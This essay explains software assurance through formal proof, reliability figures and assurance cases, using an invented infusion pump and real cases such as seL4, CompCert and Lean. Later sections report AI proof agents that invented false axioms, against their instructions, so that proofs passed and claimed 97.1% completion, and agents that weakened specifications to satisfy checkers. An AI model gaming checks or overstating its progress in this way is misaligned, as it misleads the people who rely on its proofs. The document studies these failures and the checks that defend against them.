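# Formal verification, reliability engineering and assurance cases as grounds for confidence in software

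## Claims, failures and grounds for belief

Software assurance means finding out whether people can rely on a software-based system and recording the reasons so that others can check them. It matters most where a failure can injure someone or cost a great deal, as in aircraft, reactors, medical devices and banking. Three established methods supply the reasons. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a model of a program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Reliability engineering uses test results and operating records to bound how often a system fails. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case.

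All this work helps somebody, perhaps a hospital's equipment committee or an aviation regulator, decide whether to put a system into use before they can see how it will behave there. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The justification counts as much as the outcome. A system might run for thirty years without hurting anyone and still have been an unjustified risk when it was installed, if nobody then had grounds to expect that record. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson similarly argues in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that nobody can call a download from an unknown website safe just because it happens to carry no virus.

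### A pump with a limit

Consider an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. This one is invented, and so are all its figures. Its software includes a limiter, a small program that receives a requested rate *r* and a configured maximum *M* and outputs the smaller of the two:

output = min(*r*, *M*)

With *M* at 100 millilitres an hour, the limiter passes a request for 60 unchanged and reduces a request for 150 to 100. It changes the request only when *r* is above *M*. Engineers call an occasion on which a system has to act a demand, so here a demand is a request above *M*. The pump fails on a demand if it runs faster than *M*, and the hospital's target is fewer than 1 such failure in 1,000 demands. But the claim that matters to the hospital is that no patient receives more than the prescribed maximum.

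The target is realistic. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report the same figure for the roughly 100,000-line software protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain.

### Faults, failures and chance

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. Suppose the limiter has a timing fault, so that if a nurse lowers *M* at the moment a request arrives, the program uses the old value. Most days this never happens. When it does, the program has a wrong number in memory, which Avižienis and colleagues call an error, but the error may not cause a failure. If the nurse has just cut the limit from 100 to 80 and the request is for 60, the pump runs at 60 under either limit. The error causes a failure only if the request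 is above 80.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification misdescribes what the system is for. Showing that a program meets its specification therefore does not rule out a failure.

Software failure is a matter of chance from the user's side, even though software does not wear out and the same inputs in the same internal state give the same result. A program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever those exact circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise in use. Some software experts used to argue that probability had no place in the subject because software is deterministic. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall having that argument thirty years earlier, and their answer, that this uncertainty makes probability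 applicable, is now widely accepted.

The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, which is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. The pfd therefore depends on the setting's operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs there. If the nurse's change and the request coincide harmfully on 1 demand in 50,000 on a general ward, the timing fault gives a pfd of 0.00002. In an intensive-care unit where staff adjust limits all day, the pfd might be 0.002, or 1 in 500. The same program would then meet the hospital's target on the general ward and miss it in intensive care. Similarly, the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket as dependable in that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings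 no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

### Three claims that sound alike

A claim is a statement about how a system behaves in stated conditions, for which someone offers evidence. People who say that software "works" may mean any of three claims. The correctness claim is that the program meets its specification. The reliability claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The safety claim is that the system is safe to use, which for the pump means that no patient receives more than the prescribed maximum. Exactly one of the three claims is false in each of the situations below.

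| Situation at the bedside | Program meets its specification | Pump fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 | No patient receives more than the prescribed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limiter is right, but the motor overshoots *M* on 1 demand in 200. A separate valve on the line stops the excess. | True | False | True |
| The limiter has the timing fault, which causes a failure on 1 demand in 50,000. The same valve stops the excess. | False | True | True |
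| Limiter and motor are faultless, but someone typed 100 for *M* where the doctor prescribed 10. | True | True | False |

Safety has a narrow meaning in the last column. A valve that shuts off the line could leave a patient without a drug, and a full judgement that the pump is safe to use would have to cover that risk too.

Real accidents show the same gaps. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died. As its specification required, the software kept reverse thrust off until both the left and the right landing gear were compressed. The designers had wrongly assumed that uncompressed gear always meant the aircraft was still in the air. The National Research Council regards this as a case of a faultless program with a mistaken specification.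 The official inquiry attributed the accident to the crew's failure to abort the landing, although it also noted the software's deficiencies.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiotherapy machines contained the same software error. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces patient deaths at Tyler, Texas, in part to this error in the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that mitigated the error's consequences. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself.

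A true reliability claim can also leave people unsafe if demands on the system are more frequent than assumed. The National Research Council gives the hypothetical example of a protection system for an industrial process that may fail once in 1,000 demands and is expected to face no more than 10 demands a year, which means one failure a century. If there turn out to be ten demands a day, the same probability of failure on demand means three or four failures a year. Although the system is as reliable per demand as its makers promised, the Council advises taking it out of service, or protecting the process some other way, until someone has re-examined the case or gathered more evidence.

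Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives a useful account of where such gaps open. Between what a customer wants and what a program does he finds four separate claims. For the pump they would run like this:

1. The stated requirement, that flow into the patient never exceeds the prescription, captures what the hospital wants.
2. The assumptions about the world are true: staff enter the prescribed maximum as *M*, and the motor delivers the rate it receives.
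3. Given those assumptions, a limiter that outputs min(*r*, *M*) satisfies the requirement.
4. The code does output min(*r*, *M*).

The correctness claim covers only the code. If a staff member types 100 instead of 10, this violates an assumption about the staff, and no scrutiny of the program would reveal it. Jackson therefore advises engineers to state the critical property in terms of the dose that reaches the patient, because a property stated in terms of signals inside the machine does not reliably match what people care about.

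A claim of perfection is stronger than any pfd. Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it never causes a critical failure, however long the system is in use. They chose the word over "correctness" because correctness refers to requirements that are often very detailed. A misspelt label on the pump's screen breaches the requirements but does not make the software imperfect. They judge perfection against the critical properties a system ought to have, so a program can match a mistaken specification exactly and still be imperfect.

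### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Each of these claims is either true or false, but nobody knows which when the decision is made. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that tests and analysis can strengthen belief in the claim that a component's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, but will hardly ever remove all doubt. The assessor therefore needs a way to express how strong the belief is. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence as the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt as one minus that probability.

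When an engineer says "I am 95% sure that the pfd is below 0.1%", the 95% describes the engineer's confidence and the 0.1% describes how often the system fails on demand. Suppose, similarly, that someone knows a coin is biased but has no idea which way. *Two faces of probability*, a web page from Understanding Uncertainty, points out that this person has good reason to give heads a probability of one half, having no grounds to favour either side. However, one half is the only value that the coin's actual chance of heads cannot have, because the coin is biased.

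Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world. Both are present when a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time and an observer considers the two biases equally likely. The uncertainty about each toss is partly aleatory, because even someone who knew the bias could not predict the next toss with certainty. The uncertainty about which bias the coin has is epistemic, and tossing the coin reduces it. Eight heads in ten tosses are 4,096 times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so this result raises the observer's confidence that it favours heads from 0.5 to above 0.999, though the next toss still has about a 20% chance of landing tails.

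Confusing uncertainty about a coin's bias with the randomness of its tosses gives wrong answers. A fair coin lands heads twice in a row with probability 0.25. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, the probability is half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04, or 0.34, because both tosses share the same unknown bias.

The pump example has the same structure. If engineers think its pfd is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, their confidence in the reliability claim is 0.5. Averaged over their beliefs, the chance that the next demand fails is about 1 in 200, though they know this is not the pump's actual pfd. Over 10,000 demands the hospital will see about one failure or about a hundred, so a plan made for fifty suits neither case. Buying more pumps of the same model does not average out the uncertainty, because they all share the same design. Further testing could move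 the engineers' confidence towards 0 or 1, but the pfd would change only if the pump or the way the hospital uses it changed.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

The National Research Council's study calls for explicit claims, evidence and expertise from anyone who wants others to depend on a system. An explicit claim names the property, the conditions under which it holds and the level to which it holds, because no system is dependable in every respect. The study's example is a railway signal. A wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours may be tolerable, as it only delays trains, while a wrong "go" would be tolerable only once in 100 million hours. "The pump is dependable" is not an explicit claim by this standard, because it names no specific property, conditions or level. An explicit claim would be "on general wards, the pump runs above *M* on fewer than 1 demand in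 1,000", which evidence could support or refute.

The evidence then has to connect this product, in its surroundings, to that claim. Developers need expertise because the committee declined to prescribe any method, so they must be able to choose good ones themselves. The committee did list best practices, but warned that following them warrants no confidence in a system unless there is also a carefully built case for that particular system.

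Contrary to that warning, many certification schemes prescribe how developers must work and infer from their compliance that the result is dependable. The inference is sound for a factory making bolts, because the line makes the same article repeatedly and an inspector can judge the unmeasured bolts from a sample. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, and the committee notes that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Rushby grant that certain techniques eliminate whole classes of fault and that others help on average, but they say we generally do not know at all how much a technique contributed to a particular system. Jackson accordingly calls evidence from process indirect, because it supports a claim about the product only as far as the practices yield good products, and the software industry has collected little data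 on whether they do. He cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that had US regulatory certification and gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001 because its software was poorly engineered.

Airliners are a difficult case for this argument. Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical programs in the guidelines for civil aircraft software, and he treats aircraft certification as a success that needs explaining. He attributes it partly to the confidence gained from this work before the first passenger flight, and partly to what happens once the aircraft are in service. The fleet starts small and builds up a record of flights without failure, and a regulator orders repairs when an incident reveals a fault. The safety record results from all of these together, and it is hard to say how much of it the software process would have achieved alone.

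Process evidence can show that the software in the field is the software the engineers examined, which tests and proofs cannot show by themselves. The committee regards a modified system as a new system, because a local change can alter the behaviour of parts that nobody touched. If the hospital's pumps run version 3.2 and the test records are for version 3.1, someone has to review those records before they can count as evidence about version 3.2.

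## What a proof about a program establishes

A proof can settle only one of the three claims about the pump, that the program meets its specification. A formal verification has four parts. The model is a mathematical description of what each instruction in the program does, and the specification describes in the same language what the program should achieve. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. The checker is a program that uses fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from what came before. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, describes formal verification as calculation in logic, which can consider every case, as calculation does in other kinds of engineering.

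Nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof, because the checker repeats all the reasoning. Checkers can contain faults too, so their developers try to keep the essential part small.

### Proving the limiter correct

Written out, the pump's limiter is a choice between two branches:

if *r* > *M* then output := *M*, else output := *r*

The specification has a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Whoever uses the program is responsible for the precondition. Here the precondition is that *r* and *M* are non-negative whole numbers, and the postcondition is that the output is at most *M*. The proof takes each branch in turn.

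1. Suppose *r* > *M*. The program sets the output to *M*, and *M* is at most *M*, so the postcondition holds.
2. Suppose *r* is not greater than *M*. The program sets the output to *r*, and since *r* ≤ *M*, the postcondition holds again.
3. For any two whole numbers, either *r* > *M* or *r* ≤ *M*. There are no other cases, so the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

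A tester who tried requests for 60 and 150 with *M* at 100 would exercise both branches but learn the output for only two pairs of numbers. If *r* and *M* are 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. The proof covers every pair in three steps because it does not assume specific values for *r* and *M*.

One advantage of tests is that they run the real program on a real pump. The proof covers every input in the model but nothing outside it. This model assumes that *M* stays the same while the program runs, so the proof would succeed even if the limiter had the timing fault, which occurs when a nurse lowers *M* just as a request arrives. To catch that fault, engineers would need a model in which *M* can change between instructions.

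Now consider a program that ignores the request altogether:

output := 0

The precondition is that *M* is not negative, so 0 ≤ *M* and the postcondition holds. The proof is correct, and the checker would accept it. But the patient would never receive any drug. The postcondition allows this because it states only half of what the hospital wants.

To rule out the always-zero program, we can add a second clause: if *r* ≤ *M*, the output equals *r*. With *r* at 60 and *M* at 100, the output must then be 60. A program that stops the pump whenever a request exceeds *M* would still pass. Some hospitals might prefer that, since an excessive request may be a typing error. If this hospital wants the pump to run at the maximum instead, the postcondition needs a third clause: if *r* > *M*, the output equals *M*. Each pair of inputs now has exactly one right output, and the original limiter still passes,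 with one branch matching each of the two new clauses.

### What different tools can prove

Model checking is a search through every state that a finite model can reach. A model checker would find the timing fault, and print the sequence of events that leads to it, if the model let the nurse act between any two steps of the limiter. People build the model and state the property, and the search is automatic. Large models are difficult to check because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. A model with 300 such variables can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Heiser (2019), in *Verification and seL4*, calls this state-space explosion.

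Static analysis examines a program's text without running it, usually by approximating the values that variables can take. An analysis is sound if it never misses a violation of the property it checks, but sound analyses usually raise false alarms. Suppose an analyser tracks only the range of each variable, with *r* between 0 and 1,000 and *M* between 0 and 200. In both branches the output then lies between 0 and 200, so the analyser can prove that the pump never runs above 200. It can't prove that the output is at most the current *M*, because ranges alone don't record how two variables are related, and it would raise a false alarm if it checked that property. The people using the analyser mostly sort real alarms from false ones.

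Many automatic tools now exist, but they mostly check general properties. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, compared 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. The tasks involve six properties: the program never reaches a given function, uses memory safely, frees all the memory it allocates, never overflows in signed arithmetic, has no data races (uncoordinated access to the same memory by parallel parts of a program) and eventually stops. Almost any program should have most of these properties, so nobody has to write a specification for them. But a limiter could satisfy all six and still output twice *M*.

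Interactive theorem proving can establish any property that its logic can express, including full functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification requires in every case. It also works for programs with infinitely many states. A person guides a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which fills in routine steps and checks the whole proof. This takes a lot of work because someone has to find the invariants, conditions that hold throughout a program's run. If a program keeps a linked list, for instance, one invariant might be that every backward link points to the right place. The proof then has to show that no code in the program can break this invariant.

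### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything that runs on top of it. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to prove that its C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. They went by way of a more detailed executable specification:

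- The executable specification refines the abstract specification.
- The C code refines the executable specification.
- Therefore the C code refines the abstract specification.

The kernel's scheduler, which chooses the next task to run, shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification allows it to pick any ready task or to idle. The executable specification narrows this to a search through queues in order of priority, and the C code implements the queues with pointers.

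To prove refinement, the team defined what it means for a state of the code to correspond to a state of the specification. They then showed that whenever the code takes a step from a corresponding state, the specification can take a step that makes the two states correspond again. So no sequence of steps, however long, can take the code outside the specification. User programs in the model can do anything to the memory available to them, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

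The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and is never compromised by a buffer-overflow attack. This assumes that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware work correctly. Everything that a proof relies on but does not cover is called its trusted base.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those, 11 went into work specific to seL4 and 9 into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years. However, one new feature that affected less than 5% of the code broke invariants in many places, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

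By the time the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the executable specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the proof of the executable specification had already exposed those.

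Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe later proofs that cover the compiled binary and the kernel's control over who can access what. The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it. That is an impressive record for software in continuous use, but it is the developers' own count and includes only departures from the specification. They still test the verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

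### CompCert and the random programs

The 2009 proof of seL4 covers C code, and a faulty compiler can turn correct C into incorrect machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it does not do this. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, considers a source program *S*, the compiled program *C* and an observable behaviour *B*, which consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it ever stops. The theorem is:

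For all *S*, *C* and *B*, if the compiler turns *S* into *C* without reporting an error, and *S* has behaviour *B*, and *B* does not go wrong, then *C* has behaviour *B*.

"Going wrong" means performing an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not cover programs that do this. It also does not apply when the compiler reports an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy calls such a compiler "verified, although useless". This is the same problem as the always-zero limiter. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

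CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, and Leroy's team proved each pass separately before combining the proofs. One pass assigns a program's many variables to a few hardware registers, and the method for doing this well is hard to prove correct. CompCert therefore uses unverified code to find an assignment and a small verified program to check it. The whole development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later figures of 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran on average 12% slower than those from the GCC compiler at its second level of optimisation.

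CompCert had verified and unverified parts, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the two within one program. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they had no test oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a test's result is right. Instead, they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and suspected any compiler whose output differed from the majority's. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard.

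The team reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They found six wrong-code faults in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time. Two more faults arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The theorem was true of the processor as described, but the real processor could not run the resulting instructions, and the assembler rejected them.

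About six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no faults in the middle part of CompCert, where the optimisations are, though it found faults in that part of every other compiler tested. Csmith's designers had aimed it at this part, which makes the result more convincing. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than the other compilers, and its simplicity may explain some of the difference, though simplicity did not prevent faults in its front end. Csmith could not yet generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, so the result is no evidence about how CompCert handles those.

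### What AI has done to the cost

At seL4's rates, proving a program correct takes about nine times as much effort as writing it. A few organisations have made that effort, and some verified software has been in production for years. Lean's developers cite SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. More than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that the noise follows the right distribution, and Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial data-sharing service. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over much of the work of writing proofs.

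The closest comparison to seL4 is xv6, a Unix-style teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 kernel with AI agents* that the proof took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. In some ways this was a harder problem than seL4 in 2009. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, whereas the seL4 team had restricted themselves to one because proofs about concurrent programs are much harder. The xv6 proof also covers power failures, and it applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It exposed 11 faults in the kernel and one in the standard formal model of the processor.

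One consequence that Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in response. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, so they point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond.

The two researchers designed the framework and much of the intermediate specification, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. Part of the difference comes from reasoning about individual machine instructions. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it to trust the theorem.

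Smaller teams report similar speeds. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. One researcher guided AI agents that wrote the engine, its tests and its proofs in four weeks. For one type of processor, a coordinating agent divided the work among 22 others and finished the proof within three days. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for smart contracts. Lean's developers say this took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months without AI. Special tools may no longer be necessary for proving single theorems. *RAIN* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents already do very well on a benchmark of theorems about software, and that the clear advantage of its own specialised agent was lower cost.

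The most detailed cost figures are for cryptographic code already in wide use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system built around a commercial coding agent. It works with Verus, a tool in which people annotate a program with preconditions and postconditions and an automatic solver checks them. CryptoProver proved the functional correctness of curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing the code that runs. The proof for chacha20, a much smaller cipher used in the Shadowsocks proxy, took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

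Three people had earlier spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek by hand. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with their system's time, because they began timing only after people had supplied the library's specification, a collection of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things. They had also tuned the system on this same library. Still, those advantages seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between months and hours.

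A previous version reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proof. When the researchers audited it, they found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of which were false. Verus had accepted these proofs because it takes axioms as given. The agent's instructions forbade new axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. An automatic check did enforce the rule against changing the specification under proof, and the agent never got round it. The researchers then added checks that reject any new axiom and any edit that breaks proofs in neighbouring modules, which had happened in five cases. They also gave the agent a fresh start on the 11 properties, and it proved corrected versions of all of them for $45, so it had been capable of valid proofs from the start.

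*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports the same tendency in another field. Agents handled local proof work well, but tended to weaken the statement they had to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that made the proof pass the checker. In the pump example, an agent free to edit the postcondition could delete the two clauses that fix the output at *r* or *M*, and then prove the always-zero program correct. CryptoProver blocks such edits by comparing the specification byte for byte with the original, but this doesn't help if the original was written without those clauses.

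## Where a proof stops

A proof about the pump's limiter shows that the program does what its specification requires if certain things are true of the hospital, the motor and the computer. An engineer can check every step of the proof and still be wrong about the pump, because the specification may not match what people need, an assumption about the environment may not hold, or the trusted base may contain a fault.

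### Three ways for a proved pump to go wrong

Suppose a doctor prescribes at most 10 milligrams of a drug an hour, and the drug comes as a solution with 2 milligrams in each millilitre. *M* should be 5 millilitres an hour. If a nurse copies the 10 from the prescription and sets *M* to 10 millilitres an hour, the patient can receive 20 milligrams an hour, twice the limit. The program still meets its specification, because its output never exceeds *M*. The specification only compares two numbers, the output and *M*, and doesn't relate either to milligrams of the drug.

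A better specification would require that the rate multiplied by the drug's concentration never exceeds the prescribed dose. Someone would then have to enter the concentration into the pump. This would move part of the problem from the specification to the environment, because the proof would rest on a new assumption that they had entered it correctly.

The environment can also change after the proof is finished. The limiter receives a request for 60 and outputs 60, but a worn drive belt makes the motor slip, and the patient gets 45. The assumption that the motor delivers the rate it receives was true when the hospital bought the pump. The software has not changed and the theorem still holds, but the hospital can no longer use it to determine how much drug reaches the patient.

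Suppose the compiler, which is part of the trusted base, has a fault that makes the compiled program compare only the last eight binary digits of *r* and *M*. With *M* at 100, the pump handles every request up to 255 correctly. A request for 300 is compared as 44 (300 − 256), which is below *M*, so the program passes it unchanged and the pump runs at three times the maximum. The proof was about the source code, which is still correct. A verified compiler such as CompCert would remove this danger, but the hospital would still be relying on the processor.

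Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives an example of a specification gap. Leftpad is a program that pads text to a given width, and volunteers have proved versions of it correct in many programming languages. They proved that the result has the right length as each language measures it. But some symbols that look like one character are stored as several, so a "correct" leftpad can add too little padding. Proving that text lines up on the screen would be much harder, because alignment depends on the font as well as on Unicode, whose core standard runs to 1,243 pages.

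It isn't always clear which gap a fault belongs to. Programmers once proved binary search correct for whole numbers of unlimited size, then ran it on machines where a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things classifies this as a case of wrong properties but grants that it could equally be a wrong assumption. A false assumption doesn't always cause a failure, because engineers sometimes add an assumption only to make the proof easier, and the code may work without it.

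### Sixteen faults in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults of all these kinds in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers, and found 16. They read the code, tested it on unreliable networks and disks, and spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement.

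| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted tool could pass an incorrect program |
| The protocols | 0 | |

The missing requirement was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so its server discards duplicates. Otherwise a request to add £100 to an account might add £200. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this, and that, as they understood it, the guarantee they had set out to prove did not include handling each request exactly once. Whether it counts as a fault depends on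 what users expected. The other specification fault was clearer. An example program included a check that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

The bugs in the shim layer came from assumptions about the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite newer data. Verdi deleted its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

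One of the 11 shim faults arose while verified code was running. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from Verdi's proved code ran out of memory and crashed the machine that was helping that server catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Nine of the 11 faults made servers crash or hang. Proving that servers keep responding was not a goal of either Verdi or Chapar, so their theorems could hold even for systems that stopped working.

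The absence of protocol faults is still a strong result. Protocols of this kind are hard to get right, and the researchers found many protocol faults among the known faults in mature unverified systems. The sample was small, though, and all three systems were research prototypes. The study also left out the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it can't show that those were sound.

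The faults were in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code, which makes them easier to look for. The team built a testing toolkit for those edges that detects 13 of the 16 faults. To check specifications, they suggest breaking the program on purpose. Their tool disables part of the implementation and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require that part. This test would have exposed the pump specification that the always-zero program satisfied.

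### A compression library proved by AI agents

lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that if someone compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression setting, and then decompresses the result, they get the original data back. That is an excellent property for a compression library, and one line is enough to state it.

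The theorem alone would also be true of a library that left all data unchanged. It applies only to data that lean-zip's own compressor has produced, so it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer tested the library in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The programmer used a Claude agent for the attack, and first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for a total of 105,823,818 executions. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

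It found no memory faults in the verified code. It found two faults outside it:

- **The archive parser.** This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files, and nobody had proved anything about it. It believed whatever size a header gave. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, whereas the ordinary unzip program compares the claim with the size of the file first.
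- **The Lean runtime.** This is the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, it reserved *n* + 24. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for the largest possible *n* the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a program to read far more into them. Every version of Lean up to that time had this fault.

The parser's crash exposed a gap in what the agents had specified, and the overflow was a fault in the trusted base. A proof about the compression code could not have revealed either one.

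Lean's design partly explains the 105 million clean executions, because it prevents many memory faults in any program written in Lean, with or without a correctness proof. The testing tools looked for crashes and misuse of memory, so they might well have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data. The theorem is the reason to believe that lean-zip's decompressor doesn't do this.

### When a checker accepts a false proof

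lean-zip's theorem is only as good as the program that checked it. Lean's kernel, which has nothing to do with operating-system kernels such as seL4, is the small program with the last word on every Lean proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the fault. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" any theorem at all, including the correctness of a faulty pump.

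Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. In their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they attribute the bug to a missing check in the kernel's code, not to a flaw in Lean's logic.

The forged proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. nanoda did make the check that the official kernel missed, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated fault. Its developers had already fixed that fault by the time anyone reported the one in the kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the forgery needed two different faults, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both programs.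 A second checker adds less when it shares the first one's faults. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its authors had copied that part of the design.

The developers' account is reassuring for people who write proofs in good faith, because Lean's ordinary front end, which processes what people normally type, catches the bad step. A forger has to write a program that bypasses the front end and passes material directly to the kernel. The warning in the release notes (Lean, 2026) is therefore meant for users who have to allow for malicious proofs. The forgery worked even with comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

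I would be a mistake to assume good faith from software, however.

An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may find such a fault even if no one intends fraud. CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms in much the same way.

On 22 July the developers had fixed a different kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for that release, an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the fault did not affect comparator.

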